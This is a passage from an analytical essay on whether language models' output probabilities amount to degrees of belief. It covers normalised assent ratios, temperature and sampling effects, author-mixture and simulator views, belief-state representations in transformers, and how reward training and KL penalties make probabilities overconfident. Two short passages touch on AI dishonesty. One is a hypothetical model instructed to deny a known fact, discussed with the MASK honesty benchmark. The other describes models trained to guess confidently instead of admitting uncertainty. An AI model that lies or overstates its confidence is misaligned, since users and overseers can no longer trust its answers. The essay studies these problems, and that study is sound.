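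We would also need a reason for choosing 70%. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) tests whether models use such words consistently. It gives a model a number from 0 to 100, asks for a word or phrase that expresses that probability, and then asks in a separate query what number the word or phrase stands for. Each model does this five times for each of 30 numbers, or 150 times in total. The returned number may differ from the original because the two translations disagree, or because the model uses only a few phrases and has to round. Even if a model used these words perfectly consistently, we would still have two scales to combine.

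Hofweber and colleagues deliberately leave hedges out when determining a model's credence. They think a model that writes "I am certain" should have a high credence, and that we should be able to check whether it does. If the hedge helped determine the credence, the check would be partly circular. They suggest reading "I am quite sure that p" as "p, and I am quite sure of it", and counting only the first part as assent.

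This is a good reason to keep hedges separate, but the suggested reading doesn't work for "Probably". Someone who says that Fincher probably directed *Fight Club* isn't asserting that he directed it and then commenting on that assertion. Leaving hedges out can also give absurd results when they are common. Suppose a model gives 0.80 to "Unlikely", 0.09 to "Yes", 0.01 to "No" and 0.10 to other tokens. The normalised credence is 0.90, although the model would usually answer "Unlikely". The ratio is reasonable when plain answers have most of the probability, as in the *Fight Club* example, where hedges move it by only a few points. A researcher who reports the ratio should also report how much probability it leaves out.

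### Wording, temperature and sampling

Keeling and Street's other objection to the normalised principle is that a model can give different probabilities after "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" If the ratio is 0.81 for one question and 0.70 for the other, the principle assigns two credences to one proposition. Hofweber and colleagues always ask "Is it the case that p?", which standardises the opening but not the sentence that replaces p, so strictly their formula assigns numbers to sentences rather than propositions. We could average over many wordings, but we would have to choose and weight them. Keeling and Street think such a method would need its own justification. We could also take the variation to mean that the credence is imprecise.

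Keeling and Street raise a further worry about temperature, mostly in connection with repeated answers, but temperature affects output probabilities too. If the model has a credence, that credence presumably depends on the model's parameters and not on a setting the user chooses. In the *Fight Club* example, the normalised ratio is 0.81 at a temperature of 1, 0.92 at 0.5 and 0.76 at 2. As the temperature rises further, the ratio approaches 0.75, only because the example has three ways of affirming and one way of denying.

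The sampling method can have a similar effect on repeated answers. In top-p sampling, the program keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability exceeds a threshold, and draws from that set. With a threshold of 0.7, only "Yes", "No" and "Probably" would remain in the example, and 77% of the plain answers would be "Yes". With a threshold of 0.4, every answer would be "Yes", so a researcher could make the model look completely consistent by lowering the threshold.

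Keeling and Street themselves reply that the temperature and the top-p threshold can both be set to 1, so that the program draws from the whole distribution. A temperature of 1 isn't arbitrary, because it is typically the one used in training, so the probabilities at that temperature are the ones that training adjusted. The reply seems right, and a researcher who reads the probabilities directly from the softmax doesn't have to choose a sampling method at all. But this only shows which probabilities the model learned. We still need a reason to think that they are, or reveal, degrees of belief.

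### Assent and belief

Hofweber and colleagues say it is natural to expect a higher probability of "yes" when a model believes something more strongly, other things being equal. That may be true even if the probability of "yes" doesn't equal the model's degree of belief. People who are 80% sure of something usually say "yes" every time they are asked about it, perhaps with a hedge, rather than four times out of five.

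Wagner and Abend make a similar point about a biased coin. If you know that a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the best way to predict each toss is to always say "heads". A model that aimed only at correct predictions would therefore give "heads" a probability close to 1, even if its credence in heads was 0.7. They conclude that we should ask the model to state a probability, because the correct answer is then 70% and aiming for correctness no longer favours exaggeration. How far this counts against the Minimal Assent Connection depends on what a particular model's training rewarded. If training rewarded the single best answer, the probability of "yes" could be much more extreme than the model's credence.

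Word probabilities also fail to match a model's credences if the model lies. A model might believe that Canberra is the capital of Australia but have instructions to deny it, and so give "No" a probability of 0.95 and "Yes" 0.05. The formula would then give it a credence of 0.05. Hofweber and colleagues accept that their account does not apply to such a model. It covers only what they call revealed belief, the belief that shows in a model's answers, and they are not sure that any other kind of belief makes sense for a language model.

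This restriction is serious if we want to use credences to judge honesty. If we applied the formula to models' answers under pressure in the MASK benchmark, a model that was likely to deny something would count as disbelieving it, and lying would be impossible by definition. We could apply the formula only to MASK's neutral prompts, but then we would be assuming that the model answers those sincerely, and we couldn't use the formula to check that assumption.

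### Probabilities over meanings

Some recent work tries to measure probabilities over meanings without claiming that these are degrees of belief. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, gives the example of a medical model that could recommend "urgent review" or "immediate escalation", which mean the same thing. The phrases have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15 after one prompt, and 0.20 and 0.40 after a reworded prompt. The most probable phrase changes, but the total for their shared meaning is 0.60 both times.

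In Dixon's method, the researcher decides in advance which phrases express which states, with an extra category for phrases that express none of them. For each state, she adds up the probabilities of its phrases and divides by the total for all the states, much as the normalised principle does. She then uses practice cases with known correct probabilities to fit a formula that converts her results into those probabilities, and tests the formula on new cases.

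Dixon also proves a limit on how much mistakes in the grouping can change the result. Suppose the states together have a probability of at least m, and the errors in sorting phrases and calculating their probabilities add up to e, which is less than m. The errors in the final probabilities then add up to at most 2e/m. In the *Fight Club* example, m is 0.80, so an error of 0.03 could produce a total error of at most 0.075. This is split evenly between yes and no, so the credence could move by at most about 0.04. In the example where most of the probability went to "Unlikely", m is only 0.10, and the same error could move the credence by as much as 0.30.

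In one experiment, Dixon had a model classify 200 short market commentaries, compiled from Federal Reserve data, as favouring risk, mixed, avoiding risk or unclear, and compared the results with manually checked answers. Classifications based on the probabilities of phrases were correct 88.5% of the time, against 81.5% for those based on probabilities that the same model wrote out as numbers. The phrase probabilities also had a better Brier score.

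In another experiment, Dixon simulated 520 cases in which the correct probabilities of three states followed exactly from the evidence. He ran them on two small OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025, using 240 cases to fit the conversion formula and 100 for the final test. The average error on the test cases was about 0.04 for both models, on a measure that is 0 when two distributions are identical. Ranges meant to contain the correct answer in 90% of cases did so in 94% for one model and 90% for the other. The models could answer only with one of three codes, which together had nearly all the probability, so this experiment tested the conversion much more than the grouping of phrases.

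The conversion raised the correlation between how spread out the model's probabilities were and how uncertain the correct answer was from about −0.001 to 0.74. A related paper, *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* (2026), gives one case in full. The possible states are a bull market, a bear market and a crisis. The model's raw probabilities go almost entirely to the bear market, while the correct probabilities favour the bull market.

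Dixon also paraphrased the prompts for 24 cases, and the results stayed within a preset margin 94% of the time for one model and 100% for the other. Putting the evidence before the definitions of the states reduced these rates to 71% and 81%, although the prompt contained the same information. When Dixon replaced a piece of evidence with contradictory evidence, the estimates moved in the right direction in 96% and 100% of trials. So the probabilities of words carry information about the evidence, and we can extract it fairly reliably under controlled conditions.

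The extracted probabilities may not be the model's credences, and Dixon says that the method gives no access to a model's "true belief". The conversion formula comes from comparing the model with correct answers, so it can correct the model's mistakes. If a forecaster always gave rain a probability of 0.9 on dry days and 0.1 on wet ones, we could get excellent forecasts by reversing her numbers, but the reversed numbers wouldn't be what she believed. The raw probabilities could still be credences despite the poor match before the conversion, because a model can have credences that the evidence doesn't support.

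### Definition or measurement

We can read a bridge principle as a definition of credence or as a claim about how to measure it. If "credence" just means the normalised ratio at a temperature of 1 after a particular question, then any model that gives some probability to assent or dissent has a credence in whatever we ask about. Researchers can compare these credences between models and check whether they are coherent. But nobody could discover that a model's credence differed from the ratio, and we couldn't assume that the ratio had anything to do with the model's other behaviour.

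If the principle is a claim about measurement, it could be false, and we need evidence besides the ratio to test it. Hofweber and colleagues suggest one kind when they say a stronger belief should be harder to give up. Suppose the ratio is 0.81 for one proposition and 0.99 for another, and we give the model equally weak evidence against each. The model should give up the first more readily, and this pattern should hold across many other pairs and different wordings. If it gave up both equally easily, the ratio would still describe how the model answers a question, but we would have little reason to call it the strength of a belief.

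## Whose uncertainty does a pretrained model's distribution express?

Every bridge principle starts from the output probabilities of a model that learned from the writing of millions of people who disagree with one another. When a pretrained model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6, the number may reflect only the share of their answers that would be "yes", and not how sure any of them, or the model, is.

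### A mixture of authors

Someone who predicts the next word of a text often doesn't know who wrote it. By the rules of probability, the best prediction is then an average over the possible authors:

P(next | context) = Σₐ P(a | context) × P(next | a, context)

The first factor is the probability that author a wrote the context. The second is the probability that a would continue with that token.

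Suppose someone on a web forum asks whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and the reply has to be "yes" or "no". Of the people who might be replying, 60% are sure that it does and 40% are sure that it doesn't. An ideal model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, although no author has a credence of 0.6. Now suppose every reply comes from one woman who is 60% sure that it does and who, unusually, answers "yes" 60% of the time. The model still gives "yes" a probability of 0.6, but now that matches her credence.

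Information about the author can change the probability of "yes" in the first case but not in the second. Suppose the reply starts with "As a doctor", which 9% of the people who are sure of "no" would write, but only 1% of those who are sure of "yes". In the first case, the probability of "yes" falls from 0.6 to 0.006/(0.006 + 0.036), or about 0.14. If the forum showed the author's name, the probability could go to 0 or 1. In the second case, we already know who the author is, so learning her name or job leaves the probability at 0.6, and it would change only if she changed her mind. We could also tell the cases apart by asking the author how sure she is. An ideal model would continue with "certain" in the first case and "about 60%" in the second.

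Pretrained language models can pick up slight clues about who wrote a text. The pseudonymous writer janus, in *All of janus's Comments + Replies*, reports that the pretrained version of GPT-4 gave substantial probability only to commenters from the web forum LessWrong, although the prompt never mentioned the forum.

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested the idea on an artificial encyclopedia of 10,000 articles, each a list of ten claims by a single author. A third of the authors believed one set of claims, a third believed another, and a third believed both, including the contradictions. Andreas trained a small network to predict the text without author labels. Of the articles it generated, 31% fitted the first kind of author, 33% fitted the second, and the rest fitted only the third. A linear classifier could identify the kind of author with 98% accuracy from the network's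 hidden state halfway through an article. When Andreas started the network in the average state for the first kind of author, 89% of its output matched that kind.

Andreas concludes that the network as a whole has no coherent belief about its toy world, and that the only beliefs are those of the authors it models. He extends this to any language model that learned from people with incompatible beliefs, and says we shouldn't expect the whole model to encode a belief about any proposition at all. This seems too strong. Nearly everyone who writes about the capital of Australia thinks it is Canberra, so a model would give much the same answer whichever author it inferred. That doesn't prove that the model believes the capital is Canberra, but the fact that writers disagree about arthritis is no reason to deny that it does.

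### Simulators and role-play

Janus calls a pretrained model a simulator, because it can generate text as any of a vast number of characters without being any of them. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) develop the idea in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, comparing a chatbot built on a pretrained model to an improvising actor who hasn't settled on a part and narrows it down as the scene goes on.

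Shanahan and colleagues' best illustration is the game of twenty questions. A user asks the chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it. The chatbot gives answers that fit its earlier ones without choosing an object at the start. If the user gives up, asks what the object was and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well. Suppose "teapot" has a probability of 0.3 at this point. Nobody is 30% confident that the object is a teapot, since a player who had chosen an object would know what it was. Shanahan and colleagues note that a chatbot could avoid this by recording its choice in hidden notes, which models that reason before they answer can do.

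"Role play with large language models" concludes that the simulator has no beliefs of its own and that the characters it plays only appear to have them. On this view, a model trained before the end of 2022 that names France as the football world champions is playing a well-informed person from before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup.

But some of the information in a model doesn't seem to belong to any one character. Andreas gave a version of GPT-3 a story about Pat, who watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When Pat was a physicist, the model wrote that Pat expected them to fall at the same rate. When Pat had never seen the demonstration, it wrote that Pat expected the ball to land first, and added that this was incorrect. The correction could express the belief of a narrator, who is one more character, but the model used the same physics for both stories and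 presumably would for many other narrators. Shanahan and colleagues could reply that the model merely stores these facts, as a dictionary might, so we would need evidence that the information works like a belief inside the model.

### Credences about text

We can accept the mixture formula and still say the model has credences. On this reading, the weights P(a | context) are its credences about who is writing, and 0.6 is its credence that the next word will be "yes".

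A pollster may be certain that cracking your knuckles is harmless but expect 60% of the public to say that it causes arthritis. Her credence that the next person will say so is 0.6, while her credence that it does cause arthritis is close to 0. A model's output probability would be like the first credence. It would be a real credence, but in a proposition about text rather than about arthritis.

When an author is reliable, uncertainty about what she will write can coincide with uncertainty about the facts. Suppose the text is an official history of a village, and the next word will show whether the school opened before 1900. The historian has looked it up, so she is sure, and she is the only possible author, so there is no disagreement between possible authors. If the model still gives "yes" a probability of 0.6, the uncertainty can only be the model's. And because the historian will write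 whatever is true, being unsure what she will write amounts to being unsure when the school opened. A researcher could try to create this situation with a prompt that makes a knowledgeable author very likely. She would then need evidence that the model predicts an author who is right, rather than one who merely sounds authoritative.

### Belief states inside transformers

We can write any set of predictions as some mixture, so the mixture formula alone can't show that a model has credences about the source of its text. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues looked for such credences in the activations of transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

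They generated their training text with hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves at random between a few hidden states and emits a token at each move. An observer who knows how it works but sees only the tokens can calculate how probable each hidden state is. If η is the list of these probabilities, the observer updates it after seeing a token x by

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

where T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table giving the probability of emitting x while moving from each state to each other state, and **1** is a column of ones. The division makes the new probabilities add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule, and Shai and colleagues call η a belief state.

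One of their illustrations is a source that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit. Before seeing anything, the observer gives each of the three positions a probability of 1/3, and the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Suppose the first two digits are 1 and 0. One of them must have been the random digit, so the next is either the fixed 0 or the fixed 1, with a probability of 1/2 each. These are the same probabilities as at the start, although the observer's belief state has changed. If the next digit is a 0, she now knows where the source is in its cycle, which she could not have worked out from a 0 at the start.

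Shai and colleagues trained a transformer only to predict tokens from a source with three hidden states, which were not shown to it. An ideal observer's belief states, meaning its probabilities for the three hidden states, form a fractal inside a triangle. Using linear regression, they found a plane in the transformer's 64-dimensional activations that reproduced this fractal. The pattern appeared gradually during training, and it held up when they fitted the regression to 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the regression put every point in the centre of the triangle.

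A second source had many distinct belief states that implied the same probabilities for the next token. The distances between the transformer's representations of these states closely matched the distances between the belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched the distances between next-token probabilities much less well (R² = 0.31). The activations therefore contained information about the source that was missing from the output probabilities.

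Shai and colleagues didn't test whether the transformer used these states to update by Bayes' rule. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes how attention, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, could do a constrained version of this updating. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) extends the work to sources made up of separate parts.

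The best evidence that transformers use such states comes from Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*. They trained small transformers on the joint output of two simple agents that react to each other, and found a separate representation of the belief state for each agent (R² of at least 0.992). Replacing one agent's belief state with one from a different sequence closed about 98% of the gap between the transformer's original predictions and those that Bayes' rule gives for the altered state. Partial replacements produced intermediate predictions, roughly as we would expect if the state were a credence that the transformer was using. The method did not work for every source they tried.

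Learning to predict can produce graded states that work much like credences, at least in very small models. Shai and colleagues used sources with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. An ideal observer of ordinary language would need belief states with more dimensions than a model's activations have, so a large model could at best hold a compressed version of those states.

The source of a real text includes both its author and whatever the author is writing about, so a model could have belief states about arthritis as well as about people. Shai and colleagues suggest treating different users as separate components of the source that a model has to tell apart. The model would need belief states about a subject only where the facts affect the text. If everyone wrongly believed that cracking your knuckles caused arthritis, representing the popular belief would be enough to predict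 what people write. Hofweber and colleagues would add that, in a pretrained model, the standard for even accurate states is fit with the training text rather than truth, so they are not beliefs.

### Who would hold a credence after post-training?

The mixture describes a model less well after post-training. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) found that models trained with human feedback predicted ordinary text worse than the pretrained models they came from, even after some retraining in prediction. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) discusses a theory on which a pretrained model learns many personas, or stable characters, and post-training shifts most of the weight to one of them, the helpful assistant. One term would then dominate the sum in the mixture formula. The model's answer about arthritis would depend mainly on what the assistant would write, but attributing a credence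 to the assistant would still require an account of what the assistant is.

The uncertainty could belong to the model's weights, the parameters that training sets. As Beckmann and Butlin report, David Chalmers objects that weights are abstract, that they don't change during a conversation and that they produce very different behaviour in different contexts. The second objection matters most for credences. If a user tells a model who won an election held after its training ended, the model can use the information for the rest of the conversation, but its weights don't change. The weights seem more like a rule for forming credences than like credences themselves.

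Attributing beliefs to the hardware works no better, because one chip can handle many conversations at once and one conversation can move between data centres. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers instead attributes "quasi-beliefs" to a thread, which is tied to a single conversation and survives even if the company switches models partway through. The term "quasi-beliefs" leaves open whether these are real beliefs.

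Beckmann and Butlin think switching models creates a new subject, so they prefer to treat the virtual instance, which is one model running on one conversation, as the subject. They give the example of Claude writing a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". A representation of "rabbit" is active before the line begins and guides the words that lead up to it. A replacement model would receive the words so far but none of the first model's internal states, and its own states might represent "habit" instead. A switch could also change a credence. If the first model would give "yes" a probability of 0.6 and its replacement would give 0.9, Chalmers has to say that one subject became much more confident without new evidence. It seems more natural to say there are two subjects.

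A single instance can also change character. In one of Beckmann and Butlin's experiments, a long conversation had led a model to describe itself as a "ghost in the machine". They shifted the activations stored from its earlier turns towards the assistant persona by about 15%. When asked who it was, the edited model called itself a language model all ten times, while the unedited model called itself a ghost all ten times. Perhaps a credence belongs to a persona within a conversation, so that when the persona changes, so does the subject that holds the credence. However, the new persona would start with access to everything the old one had represented, which makes it look more like the same subject with a new personality.

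Whether personas have their own credences depends partly on whether a model's representations of truth change with the persona. Beckmann and Butlin cite Lampinen and colleagues, who found that the persona affects which direction in the activations separates true claims from false ones. They also cite Sturgeon and colleagues, who found that playing a historical figure such as Darwin leaves these representations largely intact, whereas training that makes a model broadly malicious changes them more. On this evidence, a model playing Darwin probably doesn't have a separate set of credences for him, but a deeper change of persona might produce new ones.

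Beckmann and Butlin's last candidate is a persona across all its conversations, or more exactly, the mechanisms in the model that produce it. This would let us say that the same assistant answers everyone. But if one user convinces it that a company has gone bankrupt and another convinces it that the company is thriving, a single subject has both a high and a low credence in the same proposition at the same time. Beckmann and Butlin reply that this is no stranger than a person believing different things at different times, since in both cases different experiences explain the difference. That may be right, but then we can expect coherent credences only within a conversation.

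In the Canberra case, the choice of subject makes little difference, because every new conversation with the assistant starts from the same training. It matters more once a conversation supplies evidence or the model has reasoned for a while. Smolin and Wilder (2026) found in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* that the credences they inferred from models' answers changed as the models reasoned. If credences belong to instances, an average over such conversations may not be any instance's credence, as with the 0.6 on the forum.

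## What do output probabilities mean after reinforcement learning?

A pretrained model's probabilities are predictions of text. Reinforcement learning adjusts the same parameters to produce a policy, which is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output and is evaluated by how much reward it earns. The best policy for a given reward can assign a probability of 0.92 to an answer that has a 60% chance of being right.

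### Prediction and reward

Pretraining gives a model no incentive to exaggerate. Suppose that after prompts of a certain kind, the next token is A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. If the model gives A a probability of p, its average loss is

L(p) = −0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p)

If an event has probability 0.6, a model that gives it probability p has an expected log loss of −0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p). This is 0.67 at p = 0.6 and 0.98 at p = 0.9. The loss is lowest where its slope is zero, which requires 0.6/p = 0.4/(1 − p) and so p = 0.6. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if, as here, the best number to give is the true probability.

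In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extend this reasoning from tokens to meanings. Suppose that on questions where 70% of a model's sampled answers agree, the most common answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability of every wording of that answer would reduce the loss, so pretraining should already have made this change if it was easy to learn. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such change would reduce its loss. They also argue that the change is easy to learn only if the model can estimate, before writing the first token, how likely it is to give each answer.

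Now suppose that A and B are the two possible answers to a question, and that training gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. On any single question A is simply right or wrong, but among questions that the model can't tell apart, A is right 60% of the time. If the model answers A with probability p, its expected reward is

J(p) = 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p

The average reward keeps rising with p, the probability of answering A, until p = 1. Always answering A earns 0.6 on average, while answering A 60% of the time earns 0.52. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) calls the general problem "distribution collapse". It points out that even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, the best policy would put all its probability on the output with the highest reward.

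### The KL penalty

To prevent collapse, developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when they are identical. If π₀ is the pretrained model, π the policy, x the prompt, y an answer and r the reward, training maximises

J(π) = Σ π(y|x) r(x,y) − β Σ π(y|x) log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)]

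where both sums run over all answers and β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best policy, define

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z

where Z is the total that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(x,y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + β log Z. If we substitute this into J, the terms in π₀ cancel and leave

J(π) = β log Z − β Σ π(y|x) log[π(y|x)/π*(y|x)]

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the sum in the second is the KL divergence of π from π*. The objective is therefore highest when π = π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof in a slightly different form.

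Suppose the pretrained model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4, and the expected rewards are also 0.6 and 0.4. The odds of A over B under the best policy are then

(0.6/0.4) × exp((0.6 − 0.4)/β)

At β = 0.5 the odds are 2.24, so A has a probability of 0.69. At β = 0.1 the odds are 11.1, and the probability is 0.92. The probability approaches 1 as β approaches 0 and falls towards 0.6 as β grows. The evidence about A is the same at every β, so the output probability depends on a training setting as well as the evidence.

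Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, with the pretrained model as the prior and the exponential of the reward as the evidence. If the result is a credence, it need not be a credence that the answer is right. Suppose β is 1 and the reward is the logarithm of an answer's chance of being right. A then gets a probability of 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), which is again about 0.69. If we sampled many answers from the pretrained model and threw away the wrong ones, about 69% of those left would be A, even though A's chance of being right is still 60%.

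Actual training does not always follow the formula. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the policy has moved a certain distance from the pretrained model. Some recent training of reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, uses no KL penalty, as in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025). Without a KL penalty, the output probabilities depend partly on when the developers stopped training.

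### Calibration before and after post-training

The best-known measurement is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI gave GPT-4 multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects and compared the probabilities it assigned to answers A to D with how often those answers were right. The pretrained model was well calibrated, but post-training made its calibration significantly worse. On a separate set of exams, the two versions had about the same average score on multiple-choice questions, so the worse calibration doesn't seem to reflect a loss of knowledge.

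Nakkiran and colleagues later ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They sampled 50 answers to each question and measured confidence as the share that gave the most common answer. Pretrained models were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly, and small ones did about as well as large ones. Many of the post-trained models were not well calibrated, and most of those were overconfident.

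Nakkiran and colleagues separated the effect of the training objective from that of post-training in general by comparing three versions of Mistral-7B: the pretrained model, a version trained further on example responses, and a version that had also gone through direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two responses. Training on examples uses the same log loss as pretraining, and that version stayed fairly well calibrated. The version that had also gone through preference optimisation was significantly miscalibrated. This is only one family of models, but the result is what we would expect if changing the objective causes miscalibration.

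The results for reasoning models are mixed. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, measured the probabilities of answer letters in pretrained, instruction-tuned and reasoning models from five providers. Many instruction-tuned models put nearly all their probability on one letter, right or wrong, though Mistral's did not. Two reasoning models, gpt-oss and Magistral, did the same after settling on an answer early in their reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 went through several answers as they reasoned, and their final probabilities were about as well calibrated as those of the pretrained models, or better.

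Müller and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from how each company trains its models, but they had no access to the details. Reinforcement learning removes the incentive that made calibration likely, but their results show that some models stay calibrated anyway.

When a model commits to an answer early in its reasoning, we can also learn less from its output probabilities. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) compares pretrained and reinforcement-trained models on the same solutions to mathematics problems. Their next-token probabilities differ most at the first two tokens and are similar after that, so the later probabilities may still be predictions, much as they were before reinforcement learning. But after writing "so the answer must be 12", even a purely pretrained model would be almost certain that the next number is 12. The probability of the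 final answer then measures how well it fits the reasoning, which may be wrong.

### What rescaling can recover

If the pretrained model was calibrated and the penalty was 0.1, we can undo most of the distortion by raising the temperature. The policy gives A a probability of 0.917 when A has a 60% chance of being right, and 0.9994 when it has an 80% chance. At a temperature of 5.9, these become 0.60 and 0.78. A more flexible conversion could recover the 60% and 80% exactly, because the policy still gives A a higher probability when A is more likely to be right. If training had reached the optimum without a penalty, both probabilities would be 1 and no conversion could distinguish the two cases.

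Rescaling often works well in practice. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) adjusts a post-trained model's confidence by comparing it with a pretrained model's, without using labelled answers. This reduced GPT-4o's expected calibration error from 0.21 to 0.07, even though the pretrained model came from a different company. For a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had gone through direct preference optimisation, the error on medical questions fell from 0.25 to 0.05.

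However, rescaling can't restore information that the probabilities no longer contain. Damani and colleagues rewarded a model only for right answers during training, then measured the average probability of its answer tokens. On HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several paragraphs, 63% of the answers were right and the calibration error was 0.36, so the average probability must have been close to 1. The small differences between these probabilities still helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.72, the highest of any method in the comparison. On mathematics problems, the probabilities from a model trained in the same way had an AUROC of 0.52, hardly better than guessing. Rescaling preserves the order of the answers, so it could make the HotpotQA probabilities useful but not the mathematics ones.

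A low calibration error after rescaling can hide this problem. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) rescaled the confidence that GPT-5-mini stated in its answers. On one dataset, the calibration error fell from 0.329 to 0.031, but the Brier score fell only from 0.337 to 0.235, which is not much better than the 0.25 it would get by always stating 50%.

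Successful rescaling suggests that the model still distinguishes likely answers from unlikely ones, and that training has mainly made its probabilities more extreme. But as with Dixon's conversion formula, matching the success rate doesn't make the rescaled number the model's credence.

### Rewarding guesses

Reward also affects how often a model says "I don't know". In OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues consider tests that give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". On these tests, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining to answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". They argue that developers who optimise models for such tests train them to guess when they are uncertain.

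The formula for the best policy shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a pretrained model is as likely to guess someone's birthday as to write "I don't know", and its guesses are right 20% of the time. Under this grading, with β = 0.1, the best policy guesses in 88% of runs. If a wrong answer loses one point, the expected reward of a guess falls from 0.2 to −0.6, and the best policy guesses about once in 400 runs, even though the model has the same information about the birthday.

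Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty like the one in Ghosh and colleagues' betting format, but their instructions state the threshold. The model should answer only if its confidence is above t, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, or nine points at a threshold of 0.9. The threshold at which a model stopped answering would reveal its confidence, even if its probability of answering was close to 0 or 1 at each threshold.

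### Rewarding a stated probability

Reinforcement learning can favour honest numbers if the reward scores a probability that the model writes down. Suppose an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states a confidence of q. The expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term doesn't depend on q, and the first is zero only when q = p. A lower score is better, so the model does best by outputting p, as a person does when her payment depends on the Brier score.

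A reward based only on the Brier score would have a serious flaw. The model could give an answer that is certain to be wrong, state a confidence of 0 and get a perfect score. Damani and colleagues avoid this by adding a point for being right:

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model states its true chance of success, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p), which simplifies to p². Answer A then earns 0.36 on average and B earns 0.16, so the model does best by choosing A and stating 60%. The logarithmic score doesn't work here, although it is also proper. With it, A would earn 0.6 − 0.67, or about −0.07, and a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 would earn 0.

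They trained the pretrained model Qwen2.5-7B with this reward and compared it with a model trained only for correct answers. The training questions came from a version of HotpotQA with some of the necessary paragraphs missing, so the text provided often left the answer uncertain.

| Training | Right answers on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Calibration error on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
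| None after pretraining | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Reward for right answers and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

These figures are for stated confidence. The calibration reward barely reduced accuracy, and on mathematics problems it reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. Telling the ordinary model to reason about its uncertainty helped much less, reducing its error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34. The improvement on other tests is encouraging, but an error of 0.21 is still large.

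More recent work changes the reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) also scores the confidence the model states in its reasoning, and *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) replaces the Brier reward with one based on entropy.

This training still produces a policy. If "60%" is the best thing to write, the best policy without a penalty writes it with probability 1. Only the written number, not the probability of writing it, indicates how likely A is to be right.

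### Belief behind the policy

If Hofweber and colleagues are right, rewarding truthful answers can give beliefs to a model that had none after pretraining. But such rewards remove the reason to treat output probabilities as predictions. Both effects seem to have occurred in GPT-4. OpenAI reports that post-training greatly improved its performance on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common falsehoods, but worsened its calibration.

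This is awkward for Hofweber and colleagues, who calculate a model's credence from its output probabilities for assent and dissent. If A is "yes" and B is "no", their formula gives a credence of 0.69 to a model trained with β = 0.5 and 0.92 to one trained with β = 0.1, even when the two models have the same evidence and were rewarded for the same answers. They could accept this and say that the second model is overconfident, since beliefs don't have to be calibrated. But β only controls how far training may move the model from its pretrained version. Without some other sign of greater confidence, we have no reason to think that lowering β strengthened the belief.

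We can keep their view that training for truth makes belief possible and give up their formula. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, describe an agent whose beliefs and output probabilities are separate. The agent has a probability for each possible state of the world and a utility for each action in each state. It chooses its action probabilities to maximise expected utility minus a penalty, and one of the penalties they consider is the KL divergence from a default policy. If we weight that penalty by β, the same belief of 0.6 that A is right can lead to an output probability of 0.69 or 0.92, depending on β.

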